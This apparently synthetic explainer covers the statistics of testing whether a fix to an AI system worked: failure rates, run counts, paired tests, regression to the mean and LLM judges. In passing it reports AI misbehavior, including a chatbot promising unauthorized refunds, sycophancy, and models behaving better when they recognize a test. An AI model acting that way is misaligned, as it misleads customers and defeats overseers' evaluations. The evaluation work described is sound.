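# Measuring whether a fix to an AI system changed its behavior

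## What counts as a fix, and what would it mean for it to have worked?

A fix to an AI system is any change meant to stop a particular unwanted behavior, called its target behavior. People who run AI products write fixes constantly, because the language models in them sometimes invent facts, flatter users, delete files or promise things that nobody authorized. Finding out whether a fix changed its target behavior is a separate job, and a difficult one, mainly because a model that misbehaves seldom does so every time.

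In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travelers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. According to the airline's policy page, they could not claim it after flying. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The decision does not record whether the airline made the update. If it did, what would it have had to find out before telling the next customer that the problem was gone?

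Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. An invented case also makes the counting easier. Suppose a customer-service agent built on a language model sometimes promises refunds it isn't allowed to give. Its maker tests it on 200 conversations in which a customer asks for a refund that company policy forbids. The agent makes a forbidden promise in 16 of them, or 8%. The maker then adds a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to promise a refund only when the booking system confirms one. On the same 200 conversations, the new version makes a forbidden promise in 4, or 2%, which raises the question of whether the agent is fixed.

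### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from all the text so far, the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new piece added. A textbook chapter, *Mitigating Output Variability*, contrasts this with a regression model, which returns the same number for the same data. An early draw can determine the whole reply. If the refund agent's answer happens to open with "Unfortunately", it will probably be a refusal, whereas an answer that opens with "Good news" will probably be a promise.

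Some models, but not all, let developers lower the "temperature", which makes the model choose the most likely words more often. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, ignores. Besides sampling, the servers that run the model and the environment in which it acts also cause variation, according to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate additions to AI agents.

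In most ordinary software, if a programmer can reproduce a bug, one clean run after editing the code is good evidence that the edit worked, because the old code would have failed again. One clean run of a language model is much weaker evidence. Google's *Introducing AI Evals*, a guide for web developers, describes the usual temptation to look at a few outputs, decide they look okay and move on.

### What people change

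Before the user's words, a model in a product receives a system message, a block of standing instructions that the product's maker writes and the software sends with every conversation. Coding tools add rule files, which are plain text files in a project's folder, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that load when a session starts. Many of these products are agents, meaning that the model uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files or look up bookings, then sees the results and chooses its next step. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) uses the common name "harness" for everything around an agent's model: the rule files, the instructions that load on demand, and the programs that run before or after its actions.

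The quickest fix is a prompt patch, an instruction added or changed in any of these texts, which takes minutes to write. In spring 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had one that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the full line. Because a patch is just more text for the model to condition on, it shifts probabilities without guaranteeing any behavior. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes rule files as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises adding a line to them when the model makes the same mistake a second time.

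A code check is a program outside the model that blocks an unwanted action whatever the model decides. For the refund agent, it might hold back any reply that promises a refund unless the booking system lists the ticket as refundable. Anthropic writes in *Steering Claude Code* (2026) that "an instruction is the wrong tool" where something must never happen, and points developers to permission settings and hooks (programs that run at fixed moments, such as just before a command). Code checks also have gaps, because a program catches only what its author described. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote one to stop coding agents from running a command that throws away unsaved work, but it missed the same command when there was an extra option in the middle.

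A fine-tuning correction changes the model itself. It trains the model further to adjust its weights, the numbers set in training that its behavior depends on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the two usual forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

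The goblins came from that second process. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI patched Codex's prompt. The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion when that setting was off. A correction made by training could presumably also spread beyond the setting where it was applied.

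The last kind of fix is a rollback, a return to an earlier version. Developers can roll back without knowing what caused the problem, but they lose whatever else the newer version had improved. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made its model GPT-4o fawn over users.

Many repairs don't change the AI system at all. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 agent failures, almost all of them over six weeks in one personal project. Of these, 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to a change in code or configuration. In the other 57, he only corrected the damaged document. That repairs the harm, but because the agent hasn't changed, there is no effect on its behavior to measure.

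### The effect of a fix

The failure rate is the share of runs, on a stated set of inputs, in which the target behavior occurs. The effect of a fix is then a subtraction:

effect = failure rate without the fix − failure rate with the fix, on the same stated inputs.

For the refund agent, the effect is 8% − 2%, or 6 percentage points. A positive number means that the fix removed failures. In Zhang's notation, μ₀(*x*) is the chance that a run on input *x* fails without the fix, and μ₁(*x*) is the chance that it fails with the fix. The effect is the average of μ₀(*x*) − μ₁(*x*) over all the inputs in the set.

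The inputs need to be stated because the measured rates depend on them. Every one of the 200 test conversations contains a request for a forbidden refund. If questions about baggage and seat numbers were added until only one conversation in ten contained such a request, the same patch would take the same agent's failure rate from 0.8% to 0.2%. The size of the effect also depends on the starting rate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of what drives odd behavior in language models, tests prompt edits by how far they move the rate of a behavior, and treats a movement of 15 percentage points or less as refuting the claim that the edit matters. That threshold is sensible for behaviors that occur half the time, but the refund patch could never meet it, because a rate of 8% can fall by only eight points. For rare failures, it is better to give both rates than the difference alone.

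The definition makes "the fix worked" a causal claim. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) defined the effect of a treatment on one unit (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) as the difference between the unit's response under the treatment and its response under the alternative. Nobody can observe both responses, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." For example, a fourth grader can spend the year in the new arithmetic program or the standard one, but not both. People feel they can get around this problem with a light switch by flicking it and looking. Holland replied that they are assuming the light would otherwise have stayed as it was, and that they would trust the experiment much less if the light had been flickering on and off all evening.

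A language model can respond differently to the same request from one run to the next. Without its patch, the refund agent already answers correctly 92 times in 100. If a customer asks for a forbidden refund the day after the patch goes in and the agent declines, the maker has learned little about whether the patch worked, because the agent would nearly always have declined with a useless patch too.

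Holland's statistical solution was to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by giving some units the treatment and others the alternative and subtracting the average outcomes. AI developers have an easier task than teachers, because they can run the same input through both versions of a system. But when a model samples its words, each run is a fresh draw, so one run per version compares only two draws. In Zhang's words, a single run gives "an unbiased but very imprecise estimate" of the underlying rate. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a GPT model plays the part of survey respondents, therefore goes too far when it suggests that the problem disappears because researchers can observe the same simulated subject under any treatment. Real events also happen only once, and Moffatt talked to just one version of one chatbot. The closest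 substitute for observing an event again is counterfactual replay, which restores the situation of a recorded run and runs it again with and without the fix, ideally alongside a placebo run of the kind *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses, in which nothing changes.

"Without the fix" also needs a definition. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and a prompt patch has at least two natural alternatives. The old system message is the right comparison for deciding whether to ship the patch. The old system message plus a harmless sentence of about the same length tests whether the content of the rule caused the change. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues for the second comparison because any edit alters wording as well as meaning, and wording alone can change a model's behavior. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), even variants of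 an agent's instructions that differed only in whitespace changed the accuracy of one small model, Phi-4-mini, by anything from −1.7 to +4.2 points. Those were reasoning questions, not refund requests, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they make a 6-point effect less impressive.

Often two changes arrive together and nobody can tell which one changed the model's behavior. Late on a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system message to make the model less sycophantic. An employee, Aidan McLaughlin, called this "our first fix" and said the company had "found an antidote", in a post that the software developer Simon Willison copied to his blog with the old and new system messages. On Monday, OpenAI began rolling back the model, which took about a day. The new system message may have worked very well, but there was only about a day in which to observe its effect, and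 OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of sycophantic answers with and without it.

### Five claims inside "it's fixed"

When a maker announces a fix, the announcement usually runs together five claims, and no single test supports all of them.

| Claim | In the refund case | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded case no longer fails | The conversation behind the complaint now ends without a forbidden promise | Counterfactual replay of that conversation, many times over |
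| Similar cases no longer fail | Other customers, with other stories, get no forbidden promise either | Held-out cases, which played no part in designing, choosing or training the fix |
| Nothing else got worse | Customers who are owed a refund still get one | A regression suite: stored cases that the maker reruns after every change |
| The failure became rarer in real use | Fewer live conversations contain a forbidden promise | Counts of recurrence in live traffic, ideally with some traffic still on the old version |
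| The fix is still needed after a model upgrade | The new model makes forbidden promises if the patch is absent | The same cases on the new model, with and without the patch |

A fix can work on a recorded conversation and still fail on similar ones. An instruction never to offer bereavement refunds after travel would fix Moffatt's conversation but do nothing for a customer with a missed connection. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop discussion among six participants, makes the general point that a prompt can give a useful output once and still fail on similar tasks or on other versions of the model. The drop from 16 failures to 4 in the 200 refund conversations is therefore mainly evidence about recorded cases if the engineer read those failures and wrote the patch around them, but it is evidence about similar cases if the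 engineer never saw them.

Neither reading covers side effects. An agent that refuses every refund would have no failures on those 200 conversations, but it would wrongly deny every customer with a valid claim. This is why *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* scores each edit to an agent's instructions separately on the net change in accuracy, the correct answers that the edit broke, and the repair of held-out questions whose failures had the same cause. Breakage is hard to count because outputs vary between runs. Twelve fewer failures could mean that 14 conversations stopped failing and 2 new ones started, and some of those changes would occur between two runs of an unchanged agent. Zhang warns that such flips do not give the share of tasks on which the agent's expected result got worse, and De Martino and colleagues list how to define a regression when outputs vary anyway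 as one of the field's open problems.

Good results before release are weak evidence about real use. OpenAI's offline tests of the fawning GPT-4o update generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. A model may also recognize a test and behave better in it than it does with customers. Counts from real conversations can mislead too, because the mix of conversations changes. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and OpenAI retired it in mid-March 2026. Anyone who had added an anti-goblin line to ChatGPT's system message that same week would have seen goblin mentions fall sharply and could have wrongly credited the new line.

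Unlike the other claims, the claim about upgrades can fail even if the fix worked perfectly, because the new model may behave correctly without it. OpenAI tells developers that evaluations matter especially when they upgrade or try new models, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes that every rule carry the version of the model that prompted it and a date for a retest. The retest has to include runs without the rule. If the maker of the refund agent moves to a new model, keeps the patch and sees no forbidden promises in 200 conversations, the patch may be preventing them, or the new model may not make them even without the patch.

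## Why is one passing rerun not enough, and how many runs are?

If the refund agent fails 8% of the time and an engineer adds a useless line to its instructions, the next five runs will still all pass with probability 0.92⁵, or about 66%.

Suppose the engineer initially thinks it equally likely that the patch removed the failure completely or did nothing. One clean run should raise the probability of a complete fix from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.92), or 52%. Five clean runs raise it to 60%, and it takes 36 to reach 95%.

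These figures depend on how often the case failed before the fix. If the old version fails on a particular conversation half the time, it would pass five runs in a row only 3% of the time, so five passes after the fix are fairly strong evidence that it worked. If the old version fails every time, a single pass is enough, as in ordinary software. Someone with one recorded failure can't tell these situations apart without rerunning the old version on that conversation, preferably many times.

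### Why a temperature of zero doesn't help

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should always give the same output, but on real servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

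Reruns can give different answers because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Since that size depends on how busy the server is, other people's requests can alter the last digits of a calculation. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word.

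When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model for a job that the standard software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, built on this work to offer a deterministic mode. Developers who run a model on their own servers can use such a mode, but those who rent one depend on what the provider offers.

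Agents have more chances to diverge, because each small difference changes what the agent sees at its next step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The share of issues solved in a single pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

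Perfect determinism wouldn't solve the problem. Five reruns of a deterministic agent on the same text all give the same result, so they show no more than one run does, and the next customer will word the request differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the model will also run at that temperature in use. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, which is the right one, so the test shows no failures on that question even though users still get the wrong answer 40% of the time.

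### Why failures tend to go away by themselves

Engineers usually write a fix after seeing something fail, and then rerun the cases that failed. Many of those cases will pass even if the fix does nothing. Suppose a company has 1,000 test cases, and its agent fails 2% of the time on 900 of them and 50% of the time on the other 100. A first run produces about 18 failures from the large group and 50 from the small one, or 68 in all. If the engineer reruns those 68 without changing anything, nearly all of the 18 and about 25 of the 50 will pass, so about 43 cases (63%) will look repaired.

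Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A case fails partly because it is difficult and partly because of bad luck on that run, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next run. The agent hasn't improved. If the engineer reran all 1,000 cases, about 43 of those that passed the first time would now fail, and the total number of failures would again be about 68. An engineer who reruns only the old failures won't see the new ones.

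Requiring a case to fail twice before it goes on the list helps somewhat. About 25 of the 68 would fail a second time, nearly all of them from the group that fails half the time. But about half of those 25 would still pass a third run.

Jarmak saw the same effect with CodeProbe, a tool for comparing coding agents. In a single run on five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054, mostly because it was ahead by 0.300 on one task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three more times, and the lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to +0.0074. On the task with the 0.300 gap, both configurations scored 0.800 in every rerun, so the gap had come from one unusually low score in the first run.

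An engineer can avoid being misled by rerunning the old version on the same cases and at the same time as the new one, instead of using the recorded failures as the "before" figure. Timing matters because even an unchanged model can drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B model with itself on a later server instance. On questions about whether it would seek more resources or access for itself, the model gave the good answer 2.8 points less often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.6). Almost all of that gap disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so it may have come from how the scoring treated vague answers. An engineer who had changed the prompt between those two sessions could still have blamed the prompt for the drop.

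### How many runs a comparison needs

Each run either fails or doesn't. If the failure rate is *p*, the variance of one such result is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the average over *n* runs is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For two versions with separate runs, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is

SE = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}.

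By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because pure chance produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's statistical power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. That requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors past the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

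*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For the refund agent this is 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0196) / 0.0036, or about 200 runs of each version. The number changes a lot with the rates:

| Failure rate without the fix | Failure rate with the fix | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 50% | 44% | 1,080 |
| 8% | 4% | 550 |
| 8% | 2% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
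| 1% | 0.1% | 1,060 |

Detecting that a fix halved the failure rate takes 55 runs per version when the failure is common, but thousands when it is rare. The formula for the number of runs divides by the square of the difference in failure rates, so detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

The formula also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when failures are rare. It assumes the counts follow a bell curve, which fits badly when one version fails only a handful of times. Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, needs about 235 runs per version for the refund agent.

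With 50 runs per version, Fisher's test would detect the refund patch only about 9% of the time. Even five failures against none wouldn't be significant, because a split that lopsided would occur 5.6% of the time if the versions were equally good. The smallest significant result is six failures against none, a difference of 12 points, which is twice the patch's true effect. So when the test did detect the patch, it would exaggerate the improvement. Jarmak points out that such exaggeration is typical of underpowered studies, since only unusually large estimates reach significance.

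Jarmak recommends choosing the number of runs before testing, based on the smallest improvement that would change the decision. An engineer who would ship the patch only if it at least halved forbidden promises should plan for 550 runs per version, not 200. If the budget doesn't allow that, it is better to know before paying for the runs. A test too small to detect that improvement will probably find no significant difference, which people easily misread as evidence that the patch does nothing.

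### What a clean record rules out

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, the left side is close to −*np*, so this largest rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

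After 200 clean runs, the refund agent could still be making forbidden promises 1.5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs in total if one of them fails. The approximation is crude for very small tests. After five clean runs, it gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, but either limit rules out very little.

Some failures are too rare for this many runs to be practical. If an agent deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 sessions, nobody will run 300,000 clean sessions after each change to its prompt. A code check is a better choice for rare, severe failures, because its author can test directly whether it blocks the harmful command. Another option is to collect test conversations in which the failure is much more likely, though the rate measured on them isn't the rate customers experience.

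Small tests also need the right kind of interval. The textbook 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the data. If 20 runs produce no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance of failure. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, is 0% to 16% for the same result. For the patched refund agent's 4 failures in 200 runs, the textbook interval is 0.1% to 3.9% and the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%.

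Miller recommends the textbook method for tests with many questions. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that the method works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but show that with fewer than a few hundred it usually understates the uncertainty, often dramatically. Tests of a fix tend to be small, and a good fix leaves few failures, so this warning seems to apply to most such tests.

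### Comparing the same cases

Running both versions on the same cases gives more information than two failure rates. Suppose that in the refund test, 14 conversations failed only with the old version, 2 failed only with the new one, and 2 failed with both. The other 182 passed with both.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 16 conversations where the versions differ. If the patch had no effect, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The chance of 2 or fewer heads in 16 flips is (1 + 16 + 120)/65,536, or 0.0021. An equally lopsided split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the *p*-value is twice that, about 0.004. A patch with no effect would rarely produce a split this lopsided.

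Different combinations of repaired and broken conversations can produce the same two totals. If the patch repaired 12 conversations and broke none, the *p*-value would be 0.0005. If it repaired all 16 and broke 4 others, it would be 0.012. An engineer who kept only the totals couldn't tell these cases apart or see which conversations the patch had broken.

McNemar's test gives a badly wrong answer if the "before" results are recorded failures. In the example with 1,000 cases, an engineer who reran only the 68 failures would count 43 repaired and none broken, even though the system had not changed. The *p*-value would be less than one in a trillion. The coin-flip reasoning holds only if both versions get a fresh run on every case.

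Miller's version of pairing also works for scores that aren't simply pass or fail. It subtracts one version's score from the other's on each case and then computes the standard error of those differences. Because both versions tend to do badly on the same hard cases, the subtraction removes some of the noise:

variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / *n*.

If the two versions' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. The benefit is smaller for the refund agent, where only 2 conversations failed with both versions. The 95% interval for its improvement narrows from 1.8–10.2 points to 2.2–9.8. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Of the 15 pairwise differences, the number that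 were significant was five with or without pairing. Pairing requires no extra runs, so there is no reason to skip it, but it can't make up for a test that is far too small.

A paired test requires keeping the result for every case. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that computes most of what this kind of comparison needs from a table of such results: Wilson intervals, McNemar's test, corrections for multiple comparisons, intervals for grouped cases, and sample sizes. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have shown some of those gaps to be significant.

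### More cases or more runs per case

An engineer who can afford 400 runs of each version could use 400 different conversations once each, or 200 conversations twice. Miller's analysis shows which is better. Each case has its own failure rate, so part of the noise comes from which cases happened to be in the test, and part from the luck of each run. With *n* cases and *K* runs per case,

variance = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / *K*) / *n*.

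Running each case more times reduces only the variance from luck within a case, while adding cases also reduces the variance from differences between cases. In the example of 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, luck within a case accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. Running every case twice therefore cuts the total variance by about a third, while doubling the number of cases cuts it in half. Even unlimited reruns would leave about a third of the original variance.

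In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6. Miller calculated these figures from assumed variances, in which questions of every difficulty are equally common, though Jarmak cites the drop from 13.2 to 7.5 as a measured result. The calculation also contains an error. With Miller's assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between the two models across questions should be 1/12, not 1/9. Correcting this changes the three figures to about 12.9, 6.8 and 5.7. The figures would be different for an agent that rarely fails.

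Reruns are still the right choice when new cases take a lot of work to write, or when the aim is to learn about one conversation. If a customer has complained about a specific exchange, the team needs to know how often that exchange fails, and can only measure that by running it repeatedly. It is a mistake to count those runs as separate cases, because fifty runs on each of four conversations still test only four conversations, not 200.

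The same problem arises when cases are related in less obvious ways. Teams often produce test cases by rewording a few originals, perhaps with the help of a model. Suppose the 200 refund conversations are really 20 stories in 10 wordings each. If all the wordings of a story failed or passed together, the test would contain only 20 independent cases. Usually the truth lies somewhere in between. Statisticians describe it with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

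design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 10 wordings per story and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 conversations carry about as much information as 54 unrelated ones.

On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for the grouping. Evaluators can account for it by treating each passage or story as the unit, for example by averaging the scores within it before computing the standard error.

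Kaplan did this in a study that fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice to measure how much their behavior changed. Each of the 30 questions on self-interest came in six paraphrases. When the training barely changed a model's behavior, the design effect was 0.9, meaning that the paraphrases did not reduce precision. It rose steadily with the size of the change and reached 3.0 for the largest, a 43-point shift. Presumably a strong change affects some questions much more than others, and all the paraphrases of a question shift together. A successful fix could well do the same, so a design effect measured on two runs of an unchanged agent may be too low for a test of the fix.

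Kaplan also reports how large a change is still possible when a test finds "no difference". For one comparison of two fine-tuned Llama models, the estimate was a drop of 1.4 points, but the 90% interval ran from a drop of 6.4 to a rise of 3.4. Kaplan therefore didn't accept the result as evidence that any change was within 5 points. A small enough test will find no significant harm from any fix, so a claim that a fix did no harm elsewhere should include a bound like this.

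### Trying several fixes, and stopping early

Engineers usually try several wordings of a patch and keep the best. Suppose the failure rate is 8% and ten patches all have no effect. If you test each one on 200 conversations, they will average about 16 failures, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. The best of the ten will typically have about 10 failures, so it will seem to have cut the failure rate from 8% to 5%. In a new run, that patch would fail about 8% of the time, which is regression to the mean again.

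*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calculates how much this kind of selection can help a company on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Meta had privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 there before launch and published only the best score. With a median of 163 matches per model, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points to the rating through luck alone. With 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch, it would still add about 10 points, so more runs reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it.

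Significance tests have the same weakness. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which reduced the 19% to 4%. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. In the comparison of six real models, three of the five significant differences remained significant under either correction.

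The count should include every patch the engineer tried, including those left out of the write-up. The refund patch's *p*-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten patches, whose threshold is 0.005, but not after one for fifteen. It is easier to deal with selection by choosing the best-performing patch from one set of runs, then measuring it once more with new runs of both versions. Because the new runs played no part in choosing the patch, the selection does not bias the second measurement.

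Rerunning an agent until it passes five times in a row causes a similar error. An unchanged agent that fails 8% of the time will eventually do this, after about six and a half runs on average. The five passes are no evidence that the fix worked, because the stopping rule guarantees them.

Checking the *p*-value as results come in and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 makes false positives more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, a useless fix gets at least one significant result about 14% of the time instead of 5%. To avoid this, the engineer can choose the number of runs in advance and test only at the end. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the engineer can instead use a stricter threshold at every check, about 0.016 for five checks.

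### How much too small the error bars usually are

All of these calculations assume that results vary only with the choice of test cases and with chance differences between runs. Messing argues that results also depend on other choices, such as the wording of the prompts and the model that scores the answers, and that ordinary error bars leave these out. Across several tests, the usual standard errors were 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error is 60% too small, a reported margin of ±2 points should be ±5.

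More data doesn't correct this. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. In his experiment with Chatbot Arena, Messing defined the true value as the average over all the scoring models and prompts he tested. Intervals based on one scoring model and one prompt contained that value about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed each interval around the result for its own setup, which differed from the average.

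Messing's percentages describe the scores of single systems, so they don't apply directly to a comparison of two versions. If the same strict scorer judges both versions of the refund agent, its strictness raises both failure rates, and much of the error cancels when the engineer subtracts one from the other. Kaplan relies on this cancellation but grants that the scorer would still miss a change it can't recognize. Errors also remain if the fix's effect depends on the setup. For example, a patch might work only with one particular wording of the system message, and no number of reruns with that wording would reveal this.

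Reruns on a fixed set of tasks give an especially misleading impression of precision. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line tasks, are based only on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. They clearly separate 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs in its ranking of 17 models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between the harnesses that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

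Messing found that the largest source of error in a safety test was the choice of language models used to judge whether each answer was safe. That choice accounted for 43.8% of the variance, compared with less than 0.5% for the wording of the prompt. A team with a similar test would learn little from rerunning its agent another thousand times if it kept a single judge whose verdicts nobody had checked.

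## How is the behavior scored, and what if the scorer is wrong?

To calculate the refund agent's failure rate, a person or a program has to decide which of the 400 replies, 200 from each version, contain a forbidden promise.

A program can score some behaviors. It can count mentions of goblins in a text, or detect deleted files by comparing a folder before and after the run. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Such checks are repeatable and take little compute, and a change of tone doesn't affect their results. But they only suit behavior that leaves a definite trace, which a promise often doesn't. A search for "refund" would flag "I'm afraid I can't offer a refund", and the booking database wouldn't show a promised refund until someone paid it.

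Exact checks can also be wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used a language model to re-examine 175 code patches that had failed their tests but were accepted by most of the AI judges. The model disputed 41 of the test results, 18 of them because the tests seemed to demand more than the task did.

Human raters can recognize a promise in any wording, but they are slow and don't always agree. In one set of web-agent runs that Li analyzed, two experts gave the same verdict on 89% of the 84 runs that both labeled. An LLM judge is a language model that reads each output and decides whether it shows the target behavior. It can score thousands of replies cheaply, and it is often the only affordable option for behaviors like flattery or making promises.

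### Defining the behavior first

Every scorer needs a written definition of the behavior, one that settles whether replies such as "You should be eligible for a refund" and "I've sent your request to our refunds team" count as promises. An engineer who decides this after reading the patched agent's replies may, in good faith, excuse whatever phrasing the patch produced. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, recommends defining the label before seeing any effects and not telling raters which result to expect. For the refund agent, that means shuffling the 400 replies and hiding which version produced each one.

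The definition should also cover replies that take no position. Such replies may have caused the apparent drift in Kaplan's unmodified model.

### What a fairly good judge does to the numbers

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose the refund judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it would produce these counts:

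| In 200 conversations | Old version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden promises | 16 | 4 |
| Forbidden promises flagged | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| All flags | 23.6 (11.8%) | 13.4 (6.7%) |

The patch removed 75% of the failures, but the failure rate measured by the judge fell by only 43%. The difference between the versions shrinks less, from 6 percentage points to 5.1. Detecting that smaller difference against the extra noise takes about 500 runs per version instead of 200.

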